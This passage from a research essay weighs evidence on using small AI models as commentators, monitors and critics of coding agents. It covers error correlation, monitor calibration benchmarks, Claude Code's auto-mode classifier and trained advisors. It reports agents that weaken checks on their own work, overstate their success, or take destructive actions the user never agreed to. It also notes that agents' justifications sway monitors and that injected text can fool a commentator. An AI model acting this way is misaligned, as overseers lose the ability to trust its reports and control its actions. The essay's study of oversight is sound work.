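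Better procedures may not close the gap, since *No One Monitor Fits All* reports that interrogation and debate helped weaker monitors such as GPT-4o-mini less than stronger ones. A small model could instead pass doubtful cases to a better checker. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) tests this arrangement on mathematics and Sudoku, using the first checker's confidence score to decide when to call a stronger one. The more the scores for right and wrong answers overlap, the more often the system has to use the stronger checker. The first checker in those experiments, DeepSeek-Chat, was probably more capable than GPT-4o-mini, whose work it checked, so the results may be too optimistic for a small model watching a large agent.

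### Mistakes that both models miss

A commentator is most useful when it catches faults the agent misses. If each model misses 30 of 100 faults and their misses are independent, the commentator catches 21 of the agent's 30 missed faults, and both models miss the other 9. If they miss the same faults, the commentator catches none of the 30. If they share 18 misses, it catches 12 of the 30, or 40%, even though it catches 70% of all 100 faults.

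Song's experiment allows the same calculation with real reviews. In one round, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 86. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors, but only 31% of those that Claude had missed. Some errors are hard enough that any two reviewers will tend to miss them, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned the same bad habits.

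Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. The simplest version of the measure, which they take from earlier research, goes like this. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, the overlap is

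(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives each answer.

Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This effect was greater when the judge was small. They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable, even across developers.

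*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result for large numbers of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about two percentage points on that leaderboard and nearly seven on another, which is fairly small given how much all the models agreed. Both papers mostly used multiple-choice questions, but two models can overlook the same bug in code without giving the same wrong answer.

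### Is a small model from the same family a poor choice?

Models in the same family, such as Anthropic's Haiku and Opus, usually share a developer and much of their training. Using one to watch the other is convenient because the user already has access to both. But *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a reviewer from the same family may miss the kinds of vulnerability that the code-writing model tends to produce, though it doesn't measure how often this happens.

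Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the worry, though not from code. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when those answers resembled their own. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different model family than the solver, and least when a model checked its own answers. One likely reason is that many newer models already check their answers as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Most coding agents already rerun tests and reread their changes, so a similar model may repeat those checks.

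Song's results for code suggest the opposite. Claude reviewing its own code in a new session had the highest F1 score of any reviewer, including models from other developers. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that point to a real problem. Across all thirty pieces of work, the cheap model in the experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, found only 20 to 24% of the errors, against 27% for Claude, so being a different model did not make up for being weaker.

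This result deserves caution. The experiment used only ten pieces of code, the work was in Korean, and nobody checked by hand whether the scoring program had matched remarks to errors correctly. According to Song's logs, Claude had also planted the errors itself, which may have made them easier for Claude to find. More importantly, planted errors are deliberate rather than made out of ignorance, so the experiment could easily miss the blind spots that make a same-family reviewer risky.

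A small model from the agent's own family may also have some advantages. It is more likely to know about the same recent tools as the agent. In Song's experiment, 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from other developers' models seem to have been claims that some feature or tool did not exist, although that count comes from an unvalidated keyword search. Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size make more similar mistakes, so a small model's mistakes may differ more from the agent's than those of another large model in the family would.

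If two small models are equally capable and cost the same, the one from a different developer than the agent's is probably the better commentator. It is less clear that a user should accept a weaker model to get one from a different developer. A full review by a large model from the agent's own family could well catch more than a brief look by a small model from outside it. None of these studies had a small model comment on a larger model from the same family as it made its own mistakes in ordinary coding work, so a team choosing between Haiku and an outside model for an Opus agent would have to test both on errors that Opus really made and failed to notice.

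## What short, rapid reviews catch, miss and wrongly flag

How often a commentator catches a failure depends heavily on where the evidence of it is. Some failures are visible in a single turn, while others can be found only by comparing the work with the original request, looking at other files, running the program, or following the agent over many turns. Keeping the digest and the remark short does much more harm with some failures than with others.

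### Where failures leave their evidence

A commentator is most likely to catch failures such as an exposed password, a destructive command or a weakened test, because they are usually visible in a single turn and one sentence is enough to name the file and the problem. A command that deletes a folder is short, so it appears in full even in a digest that cuts off each entry at 2,000 characters, as the July observer's does, but a password near the end of a long configuration file may be cut off. An edit that loosens a test often contains both the old and the new version, so the commentator can compare them without opening any files. A simple script could also catch many of these failures.

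A dropped requirement is harder to notice because nothing in the turn looks wrong. Suppose a user asks for a data export that handles empty files, keeps the column order and logs every failure, and the agent writes a tidy export without the log. To notice the omission, the commentator needs the request and has to check the work against each item. If the user wrote the request eight turns ago, a digest of the latest turn won't contain it. If the request was long, the cut-off may remove its last few items. A one-sentence remark can report the missing log, but if the agent dropped four requirements, it will probably mention only one.

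Other failures leave no evidence in the turn. An agent might change a date format that three other programs rely on, without opening any of them. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes AI reviewers that check the company's pull requests and can open source files and search the code. Even so, Cloudflare reports that they can flag a change to a format two programs share but can't confirm that every program using it still works. They also struggle with bugs that depend on timing, like the double withdrawal described earlier. A commentator with only a digest could do little more than suggest checking what else uses the format, and that advice would fit many sound turns. A longer remark wouldn't help, because the commentator has nothing more to report.

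Gradual drift is visible only across many turns. An agent asked to speed up a page might add a cache, then a setting to switch the cache off, then a new library to manage settings. Each step makes some sense, and a digest of the latest turn shows only the library. A commentator that kept its earlier digests could see the drift, but it would have more to read each turn. The one-sentence limit is less of a problem for reporting drift, since "the user asked for a faster page and this turn replaces the settings system" fits in a sentence.

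The research lab Transluce ran into several of these limits in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. Its judge was Claude Opus 5, a large model that read each transcript and reasoned at length. Omissions, such as an agent declaring work ready to merge without starting the required review, were hard to catch because the judge had to check the entire transcript. Without the codebase, the researchers couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

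### Finding the step that went wrong

Models are poor at finding the important step in a long record, so giving a commentator the whole record wouldn't be enough. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) collected 102 failed attempts by coding agents at realistic tasks. Experts marked the decisive error in each, the first step where a different choice would have let the agent succeed. To check the marks, the step was corrected in 30 of the records and the agent was restarted from there. It succeeded all 30 times.

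These records average about 50 steps and nearly 300,000 characters. Tool output often makes up more than 70% of a record, and most of it is unrelated to the failure. Wang and colleagues built a system that hides output unless it contains code changes or signs of failure, and lets the model open the hidden parts as needed. The system also makes a first guess from the test errors. It located the exact step more often than the best earlier methods, by 10.8% with a reference solution and 21.6% without one. A digest made this way would keep the error at the end of a long test run, which a fixed cut-off can lose.

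Accuracy is low even on easier records. *FALAT* (2026) used a benchmark of general-purpose agents, whose records are shorter and less cluttered than those of coding agents. Its method found the exact faulty step in 46.0% of one group of cases and 29.1% of a harder group, compared with 37.3% and 17.0% for an earlier method. In October, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still described model judges as potentially unreliable on long records.

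These tests only partly resemble a commentator's job. The model was told that the attempt had failed, and Wang and colleagues also gave it the failing test. A commentator isn't told whether anything is wrong, but it has to judge only the latest turn, which is easier than picking one step out of fifty.

A small commentator also has to judge before anyone knows how the work will end. The experts in *TrajAudit* counted a wrong idea as an error only once the agent had settled on it, not while it was still exploring. A commentator reading halfway through may not be able to tell exploring from settling, so it could easily object to an idea the agent was about to drop.

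### Apollo Research's comparison of sixteen models

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, published the broadest comparison of models as judges of coding sessions, *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, in July 2026. Apollo took real sessions from its own collection and the public SWE-chat collection, and had a model insert failures into them. A filter then removed the implausible results, leaving 2,904 sessions in three datasets. The failures were of five types: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of safety and security problems.

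Sixteen models scored each session from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Each model read the whole session and a detailed scoring guide. It was told which type of failure to look for, but not what Apollo had inserted or where. Apollo compared the scores with reference scores from a slower process, in which several models that had been told about the inserted failure scored each session and then reviewed and corrected one another's work. The researchers checked 100 of the reference scores by hand and agreed with 99.

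Apollo measured rank correlation and average error. Rank correlation shows how well a model orders the sessions by severity, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. Average error is how many points a model's scores differ from the reference on average. A model can rank sessions well and still score all of them too low.

Larger and newer models generally did better on both. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation, 0.90, and Sonnet 5 came close at 40% of the cost. With built-in reasoning off, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both scored 0.89, while the small models GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.72, 0.69 and 0.67. Reasoning raised the small models' scores by 0.06 to 0.09 but hardly changed the largest models' scores.

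The small models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.4 Mini identified violations but treated them as acceptable because of the setting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to grade how well the agent had done its task. Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations, which is a serious problem for anyone planning a Haiku commentator, because users couldn't tell a missed violation from sound work. But a low price didn't always mean poor judgement. Apollo recommended Gemini 3 Flash as its cheap judge, at about four cents a session.

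Some failures were also easier to judge than others. In Apollo Research's follow-up, *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), three models (GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored 1,094 sessions. The table shows their average results.

| Inserted failure | Average error, in points | Rank correlation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Unwanted deletions | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Exposed personal data | 0.80 | 0.86 |
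| Exposed credentials | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Ignored instructions | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Safety and security problems | 1.36 | 0.77 |

A model can spot a deletion from the command alone, but to spot an ignored instruction it has to compare the agent's actions with something the user wrote earlier, perhaps much earlier. The models had the whole session, so missing text can't explain why they did worse on ignored instructions. A commentator given only a digest would probably do even worse, because the digest might omit the instruction.

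### From a score to a flag

Apollo's judges gave scores, but a commentator has to decide whether to write a remark. Suppose a program showed a remark whenever the score was 7 or higher. In one Apollo example, the user asked for a bug fix and some tests, and the agent ran an entire production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to real data. The reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, so the user would have seen a remark. Opus 4.8 gave it 5 because the damage was recoverable, and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, so neither score would have triggered a remark.

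In another example, the agent saved a website token that was public by design, and the reference score was 2. GPT-5.5 gave this session a 7 as well, which would have been a false alarm, so no threshold could have separated the two sessions for that model. Opus 4.8 gave it a 3, so a threshold of 5 would have classified both sessions correctly. Two examples are too few to show that Opus 4.8 is the better judge, but they show why a team should set the threshold separately for each model, using sessions the team has already checked.

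No flagging threshold removes the trade-off between misses and false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour in question answering, reasoning and code generation, and found this trade-off consistently. Combining models can reduce both kinds of error. Apollo found that averaging two cheap models' scores was often more accurate than using one expensive model's score. The best combinations used models from different developers, because models within the Claude family tended to misjudge the same sessions, as did models within the GPT family.

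Apollo acknowledges weaknesses in the study. Other models produced the reference scores, so a judge could do well by sharing their biases. The failures were artificial, and only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10. The bigger difference from a commentator is that Apollo's judges read complete sessions after they had ended and wrote a long, structured explanation. Gemini 3 Flash typically took about 36 seconds, though Apollo isn't fully confident in its timings, and cost more than a hundred times the estimated price of a `/buddy` remark.

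Writing an explanation before scoring matters a lot. When Apollo told the models in its follow-up to score without first writing out their reasoning, the average error rose from 0.98 to 1.23 points, more than after any other single cut to the instructions, and the rank correlation fell by 0.07. Switching on the models' built-in reasoning made up for most of the loss. It therefore seems sensible to keep the remark short but let the commentator reason first, out of the user's sight. At the Haiku prices used earlier, 500 tokens of reasoning would add about $0.0006 a turn, raising the cost of a hundred turns from two or three cents to eight or nine.

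### A small reviewer with better documentation

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) tested whether better-organised code helps a small model find faults. Gemma 4 e4b, an open model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, reviewed a Python program of about 500 lines containing 11 planted faults, none of which the program's tests caught.

One version of the program was ordinary Python. The other specified exactly what kind of data each function accepted and returned, and kept the rules for each part of the program next to the code they applied to. In half of the reviews, Gemma also received a small documentation tool's summary of the other parts of the program that the function used.

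| What the reviewer had | Faults found, of 11 | Catch rate | Precision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary code | 6 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary code and documentation tool | 9 | 81.8% | 100% |
| Constrained code | 9 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Constrained code and documentation tool | 10 | 90.9% | 95.7% |

The rise from 54.5% to 90.9% represents four more faults caught, 10 instead of 6, in one small program that the experimenter wrote for the test. Winninger calls the results preliminary and says they may not hold in a larger test. The experiment also tested reviews of a codebase one function at a time, so it doesn't give a catch rate for reviews of an agent's turns.

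The paper does show how much a review depends on what the reviewer can see. One planted fault produced wrong totals unless the data arrived sorted by category. The code was the same in the ordinary and constrained versions, but only the constrained version stated that the data could arrive in any order, and Gemma found the fault only there. The paper describes the ordinary version inconsistently. In one place the reviewer received the function and the project's general rules, and in another it received only the function. If it received only the function, part of the improvement came from telling the reviewer the rules.

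Gemma missed one fault every time, a line that silently skipped any record with a certain mark. Such a line could be legitimate, and nothing in the code or the rules forbade it.

Winninger's failed first attempt may be more relevant to a commentator than the final result. Gemma reviewed each function once and found 4 of 8 faults with the constrained code and documentation tool, compared with 5 with the ordinary code. It tended to find one striking problem and stop. Winninger then had it read each function several times with a different question each time, such as whether the code matched its description or had undeclared side effects, and it found 7 of the same 8 faults. For one function with four planted faults, a single reading produced one finding and the repeated readings produced eight.

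A commentator normally reads a turn once and writes one remark. If it behaves like Gemma, an obvious but minor problem could cause it to miss a serious one in the same turn. Asking separately about deleted files, weakened tests and the user's instructions might avoid this, but would take several calls instead of one.

### How a fast gate compares

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode also has to judge quickly from a shortened record. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it runs on Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, and reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. It checks shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do real damage, but not ordinary edits to files in the project. Its error rates therefore cover only overstepping by the agent, not bugs in its code.

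The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the same model reviews it again and reasons before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

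The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The classifier missed 17% of the real oversteps, but there were only 52 of them, so that is about nine actions and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work. Even when a dangerous command is easy to see in a single turn, judging it may therefore require a careful reading of the user's request.

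When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tools' output, it missed more of the real oversteps, perhaps because the agent's justifications swayed it. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A short record can therefore work better than a long one if someone chooses carefully what to leave out. Leaving out the same material would be a poor choice for a commentator that looks for bugs, because it couldn't tell from the tool calls whether the tests had passed.

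Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer study with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89% of these commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and Anthropic's improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. The classifier may do much worse on vague requests. A second-hand summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that in an independent test on ambiguous infrastructure tasks, the classifier let through 81% of overreaching actions and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones.

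### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a commentator's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low, because most turns are sound. Suppose 4 of an agent's 200 turns contain a consequential error, and the commentator catches 80% of bad turns and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On average, it flags 3.2 of the 4 bad turns and 9.8 of the 196 sound ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 25%.

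In general, if *b* is the share of turns that are bad, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

For half of its flags to be right, the commentator can raise only 3.2 false flags in 196 sound turns, a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. The next table holds the catch rate at 80% and varies only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
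| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10% | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% |
| 5% | 3.2 | 9.8 | 25% |
| 1.6% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 77% |

A better catch rate helps much less. If the commentator caught all four bad turns and still flagged 5% of the sound ones, its precision would be only 29%.

Auto mode's error rates show how a second stage of review can reduce false flags. If those rates applied to these 200 turns, the fast filter alone would raise about 4 true flags and 17 false ones, a precision of 18%. Both stages together would raise about 3 true flags and 1 false one, a precision of 81%. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured single actions, and ordinary bugs are probably harder to judge than dangerous commands.

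The share of bad turns is the least certain number in the calculation. Transluce found that 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening a check on its own work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. But a session can contain many turns. If every session had 20 turns and each affected session had only one bad turn, at most about 1 turn in 540 would have either problem. If a commentator looked only for these two problems, with the same 80% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate, about 3% of its flags would be correct. Counting ordinary bugs and dropped requirements would raise the share of bad turns, perhaps by a lot.

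The share also varies between users. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one person's sessions, possibly because that person's projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break. A commentator that is useful in those projects could therefore be mostly wrong in others.

Looking for more kinds of problem also produces more false alarms. If a commentator checks for five kinds of failure and wrongly reports each on 1% of sound turns, it will flag nearly 5% of sound turns, assuming the mistakes are independent. This was less of a problem for Apollo's judges because each had a specified failure to look for.

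### How Cloudflare reduced the noise

For their first AI reviewer, Cloudflare engineers gave a model the changed lines and a rough prompt asking it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that weren't there, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

The company replaced this with up to seven specialised reviewers, each with lists of what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for instance, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, as well as problems in code the change doesn't affect. A program removes generated files and other clutter before the reviewers start. Then a coordinator running on a more powerful model merges duplicate findings, discards speculation and minor complaints, and checks uncertain findings against the source code.

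In its first month, the system completed 131,246 reviews and reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare says it kept the number low on purpose and credits much of this to the lists of things to ignore. But it doesn't report how many findings were correct or how many real bugs the coordinator discarded, so although the system became quieter, its precision can't be judged from this account. Engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of merge requests, but this is little evidence of the quality of ordinary findings, because most of them don't block anything and engineers can ignore them without overriding the system.

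The system is also far more elaborate than a commentator. An average review costs $1.19, takes several minutes and covers a finished change. Even the cheapest kind, for changes of ten lines or fewer, uses two models and costs 20 cents. A commentator could use the same lists of things to ignore at almost no cost. It would also be affordable to have a strong model check every flag if flags were rare, as in the example, where it would have to check only 13 of the 200 turns.

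### Silence as the default

When 4 turns in 200 contain a consequential error, sound turns outnumber bad ones 49 to 1. A warning sign must therefore be 49 times as common in bad turns as in sound ones to make an error as likely as not. If missing error handling appears in 40% of bad turns and 20% of sound ones, seeing it raises the chance of a consequential error from 2% to only about 4%. If the agent deletes a failing test in 10% of bad turns and 0.1% of sound ones, seeing that raises the chance to 67%. A commentator should mention the deleted test and usually keep quiet about the error handling, even though the advice about error handling is reasonable.

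Silence therefore makes sense as the default. A commentator that must comment on all 200 turns will write at least 196 remarks that report no consequential error, and the four that matter will look much like the rest. A creature that chats about every turn has this problem, and Anthropic's instruction to the July observer to expect silence is a sensible way to reduce it.

A commentator that waits for stronger evidence will miss more errors. How strong the evidence should be depends on how much harm errors and interruptions do. If checking a flag takes two minutes and each error caught saves an hour, the 13 flags in the first example take 26 minutes to check and save more than three hours, even though most of them are wrong. A precision of 25% could be well worth accepting for a user who would otherwise find the errors too late. This calculation assumes that the user checks the thirteenth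 flag as carefully as the first, but people often pay less attention after repeated false alarms.

A quiet commentator also needs to show that it is working. Cloudflare's engineers often cancelled reviews because a model that was thinking for a long time looked as if it had crashed. Displaying a "still thinking" message every 30 seconds almost eliminated the problem. A small mark beside each turn could show that the commentator had read it, although some users would probably take the mark as approval.

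## Whether the coding agent acts on a remark, and whether that helps

Whether the coding agent acts on a remark depends partly on how the remark reaches it, because an agent has more reason to obey its user than to obey another model.

### How a remark reaches the agent

A remark reaches the agent most slowly when the user has to pass it on, as with the `/buddy` creature. The remark then becomes an ordinary instruction, so the agent will normally follow it, even if the commentator was wrong and the user didn't check.

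A program can also put the remark straight into the agent's conversation. Reports from the July observer arrive between turns, when the agent may already have told the user that the work is finished. A hook at the end of a turn can return the remark to the agent so that it can fix the problem before the user gets control back. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that delivers guidance during a turn, between tool calls.

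A label marks the observer's reports as advice without the user's authority. One good reason for this is security, because a commentator reads tool output, which can include text that an attacker put in a file or on a web page. If its remarks counted as the user's instructions, anyone who fooled the commentator could give the agent orders. The label also lets the agent overrule a commentator that is wrong, but it makes a correct remark easier to dismiss.

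Nobody seems to have measured the label's effect by sending the same remark with and without it. The closest evidence comes from *Advisor tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature that lets an agent consult a second model. In Anthropic's tests, when a user message reminded the agent to consult the advisor, Sonnet did so immediately in 74% of attempts and Haiku 4.5 in 98%. On tasks where the agent would otherwise have waited until its seventh response or later, performance was 3 to 4 percentage points lower when the reminder came before the second response. Agents may therefore obey a user message even when ignoring it would be better, and a label that invites some doubt could help prevent this. But consulting a tool is much easier than giving up an approach, so agents might resist a correction more.

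Developers can also tell the agent how to weigh advice. Anthropic suggests prompting the agent to give the advisor's guidance "serious weight", but to depart from it if a step fails or a file contradicts the guidance. A small commentator's remarks probably deserve less weight than a large advisor's, but the rule about contrary evidence suits them just as well.

Some agents fail to use even clear feedback. In one example from *Seq@K* (2026), the tests called a function that the task description never named, and two models received the same error report, which named the function. Sonnet 4.6 fixed its code, but Qwen3 Coder Flash did not define the function in any of its revisions and at one point resubmitted the same code. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it is a reason to measure each agent's use of feedback separately.

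### Correcting a wrong course or abandoning a right one

After a remark, the coding agent may correct a wrong approach, keep a wrong approach, keep a right approach, or abandon a right approach. Only the first outcome improves the work, and the last makes it worse.

A commentator that is usually right can still lower the success rate if it mostly interrupts sound work. Suppose an agent would complete 90 of 100 tasks correctly without remarks, and the commentator judges 80% of tasks correctly, whether they are going well or badly. It then flags 8 of the 10 tasks that are going wrong and 18 of the 90 that are going well. If the agent corrects its course in 4 of the 8, but abandons a sound approach and fails in 6 of the 18, it completes 88 tasks instead of 90.

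| Result | Tasks, of 100 |
| :- | :- |
| Wrong course corrected | 4 |
| Wrong course kept | 6 (4 flagged, 2 not) |
| Right course kept | 84 (12 flagged, 72 not) |
| Right course abandoned | 6 |

The agent now completes 88 tasks instead of 90, even though it responds more often to correct remarks than to wrong ones. This commentator would help only an agent that fails more than about 14% of the time, according to the formula from Vasudev and colleagues given earlier. If the commentator halved its false flags to 9, the agent would abandon only 3 sound approaches and complete 91 tasks.

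Even a remark that correctly identifies an error can interrupt a run that would have succeeded. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through the command line, found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and the agents recovered from those errors. A commentator that points out such an error may get credit for a correction the agent was about to make, or may distract the agent from making it.

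A success that follows a remark may also be luck, because an agent that fails a task may succeed the second time without any advice. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing different actions with the same number of attempts.

### Warnings that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues tested two interventions, undoing an action and adding a warning. The warning is closer to a remark. A critic with just 0.6 billion parameters triggered it, and it stated only that the agent was likely to fail. In another version, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation to fit the situation whenever the critic raised an alarm. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the question-answering benchmark.

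| Agent | No critic | Standard warning | Explanation fitted to the situation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 | Not reported |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 |

The fitted explanation undid some of the harm to Qwen but made things much worse for MiniMax. A larger critic would probably not have solved the problem, since one with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one.

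Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the agent's first or second action. In those runs the agent would have succeeded immediately without the intervention. Instead, it often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions. A remark at the end of a coding turn could do similar harm by prompting the agent to change a solution that may already be correct.

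The critic's judgement added little. When the program undid Qwen's actions at the critic's request, Qwen answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% when it undid actions at random equally often. A simple rule against intervening in the first five steps gave 53%. All three results were below the 57% Qwen achieved without any intervention.

None of these tasks involved code, and the standard warning did not specify what was wrong. Warnings also helped somewhat where agents usually failed. In the simulated household tasks, they raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

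### Course corrections at Meta

Wink is better evidence for coding, because Meta tested it on engineers' real work. Its reviewer reads the session record every few steps while the agent keeps working, and looks for departures from the user's instructions, loops and repeated misuse of tools. When it finds one, Wink adds guidance, hidden from the engineer, to the agent's conversation. Nanda and colleagues do not describe the live reviewer as a small model, so Wink is better evidence about mid-turn remarks than about small commentators.

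For 15 days, Meta switched Wink on for a random half of its live traffic. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, a relative reduction of 4.2%. Sessions with Wink used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Sessions were 4.3% shorter, but the difference was not statistically significant. These averages include sessions that received no guidance, so the effect was probably larger where Wink intervened.

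None of these measures shows whether the finished code was better. Engineers may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help, or because they noticed fewer of its mistakes. The remarks can't have reassured the engineers, who never saw them.

Wink's best-known figure is a recovery rate of about 91% in sessions with one intervention; the rate was 79% in sessions with several. A language model counted an agent as recovered if it made progress and did not repeat the problem in the next 15 steps. All of these agents had received guidance, so we can't tell from these rates how many would have recovered without it. Nanda and colleagues note that some recovered before late guidance arrived.

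In a separate test with a comparison group, the reviewer checked two sets of sessions, but only one set received its guidance. It found a problem in 18.6% of checks without guidance and 15.1% with guidance, a reduction of about a fifth. This measure isn't quite the same as the recovery rate, since it includes new problems, but it gives a more realistic idea of how much Wink changed.

The team also examined a sample of sessions in which the agent had not recovered. The agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of them and stopped too early in 22%. About 15% of all sessions with guidance ended without a recovery, so if the sample was typical, agents openly ignored the guidance in only about 6% of all sessions with guidance. The program put the guidance in tags called system reminders, which an agent may take more seriously than a report labelled as advice.

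### Small models trained to advise larger ones

The strongest evidence that a small model can help a larger coding agent comes from models trained to do so. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads the task, as much of the agent's work as fits in its context window, and its own earlier feedback. It checks for twelve kinds of error, a list inspired by the earlier system SWE-PRM, and gives one or two sentences of advice on each error it finds. It is not allowed to suggest commands or code. Near the end of its 150-step limit, the agent also gets a reminder to submit its work.

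The critics first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. A judge model then rated a sample of the small critic's critiques and found only 29% both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus's. Another 53% of the small critic's critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter critic further on pairs of better and worse critiques.

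The critics were tested with six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With a trained critic, the agents solved between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points more of the issues than they did alone. An untrained small model in the same role changed the agent's behaviour but helped much less. With the untrained 4-billion-parameter model as critic, Qwen3-32B submitted a solution in 90.0% of runs instead of 74.8%, but the share of issues it solved rose only from 8.8% to 10.2%. With Opus as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8%, but the cost per issue rose from 5 cents to 28 cents.

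Qwen3-32B failed more than nine in ten issues on its own, so the critics had far more chances to help than to harm. The critics had also trained on other issues from the same software projects as the test. On a second benchmark, in seven programming languages that the critics had not trained on, the gains were only 2.6 to 3.6 points.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, tested whether small advisors could help much stronger models. They trained small open models, such as one with 7 billion parameters, by rewarding them according to how well the larger model did with their advice, and left the larger model unchanged. In the coding test, the advisor commented every five steps, and the reward favoured both correct fixes and fewer steps.

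| Arrangement | Issues solved | Average steps |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 61.2% | 19.1 |
| With an untrained advisor | 52.6% | 13.7 |
| With a trained advisor | 61.2% | 14.4 |

With the untrained advisor, the agent finished sooner but solved about four fewer of the 49 test issues. Training the advisor eliminated that loss and kept most of the time saved. The trained advisor also cut the steps taken by Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model it had not trained with, from 31.7 to 26.3 (about 17%) without lowering its success rate. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 24.6%, which matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

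This is probably the positive result closest to a small model commenting on a leading coding agent, but the agent worked faster without fixing more bugs. All the issues, including the 56 used for training, came from one software project, so the advisor may have learned details specific to that project.

Asawa and colleagues did improve correctness on a tax-return test, using a setup closer to that of a commentator. The larger model made a first attempt, the advisor commented on it, and the model revised its answer. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, while a trained one raised it to 76.8%. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 cases. Each had one correct answer that could serve as a reward in training, a clearer signal than most coding turns offer.

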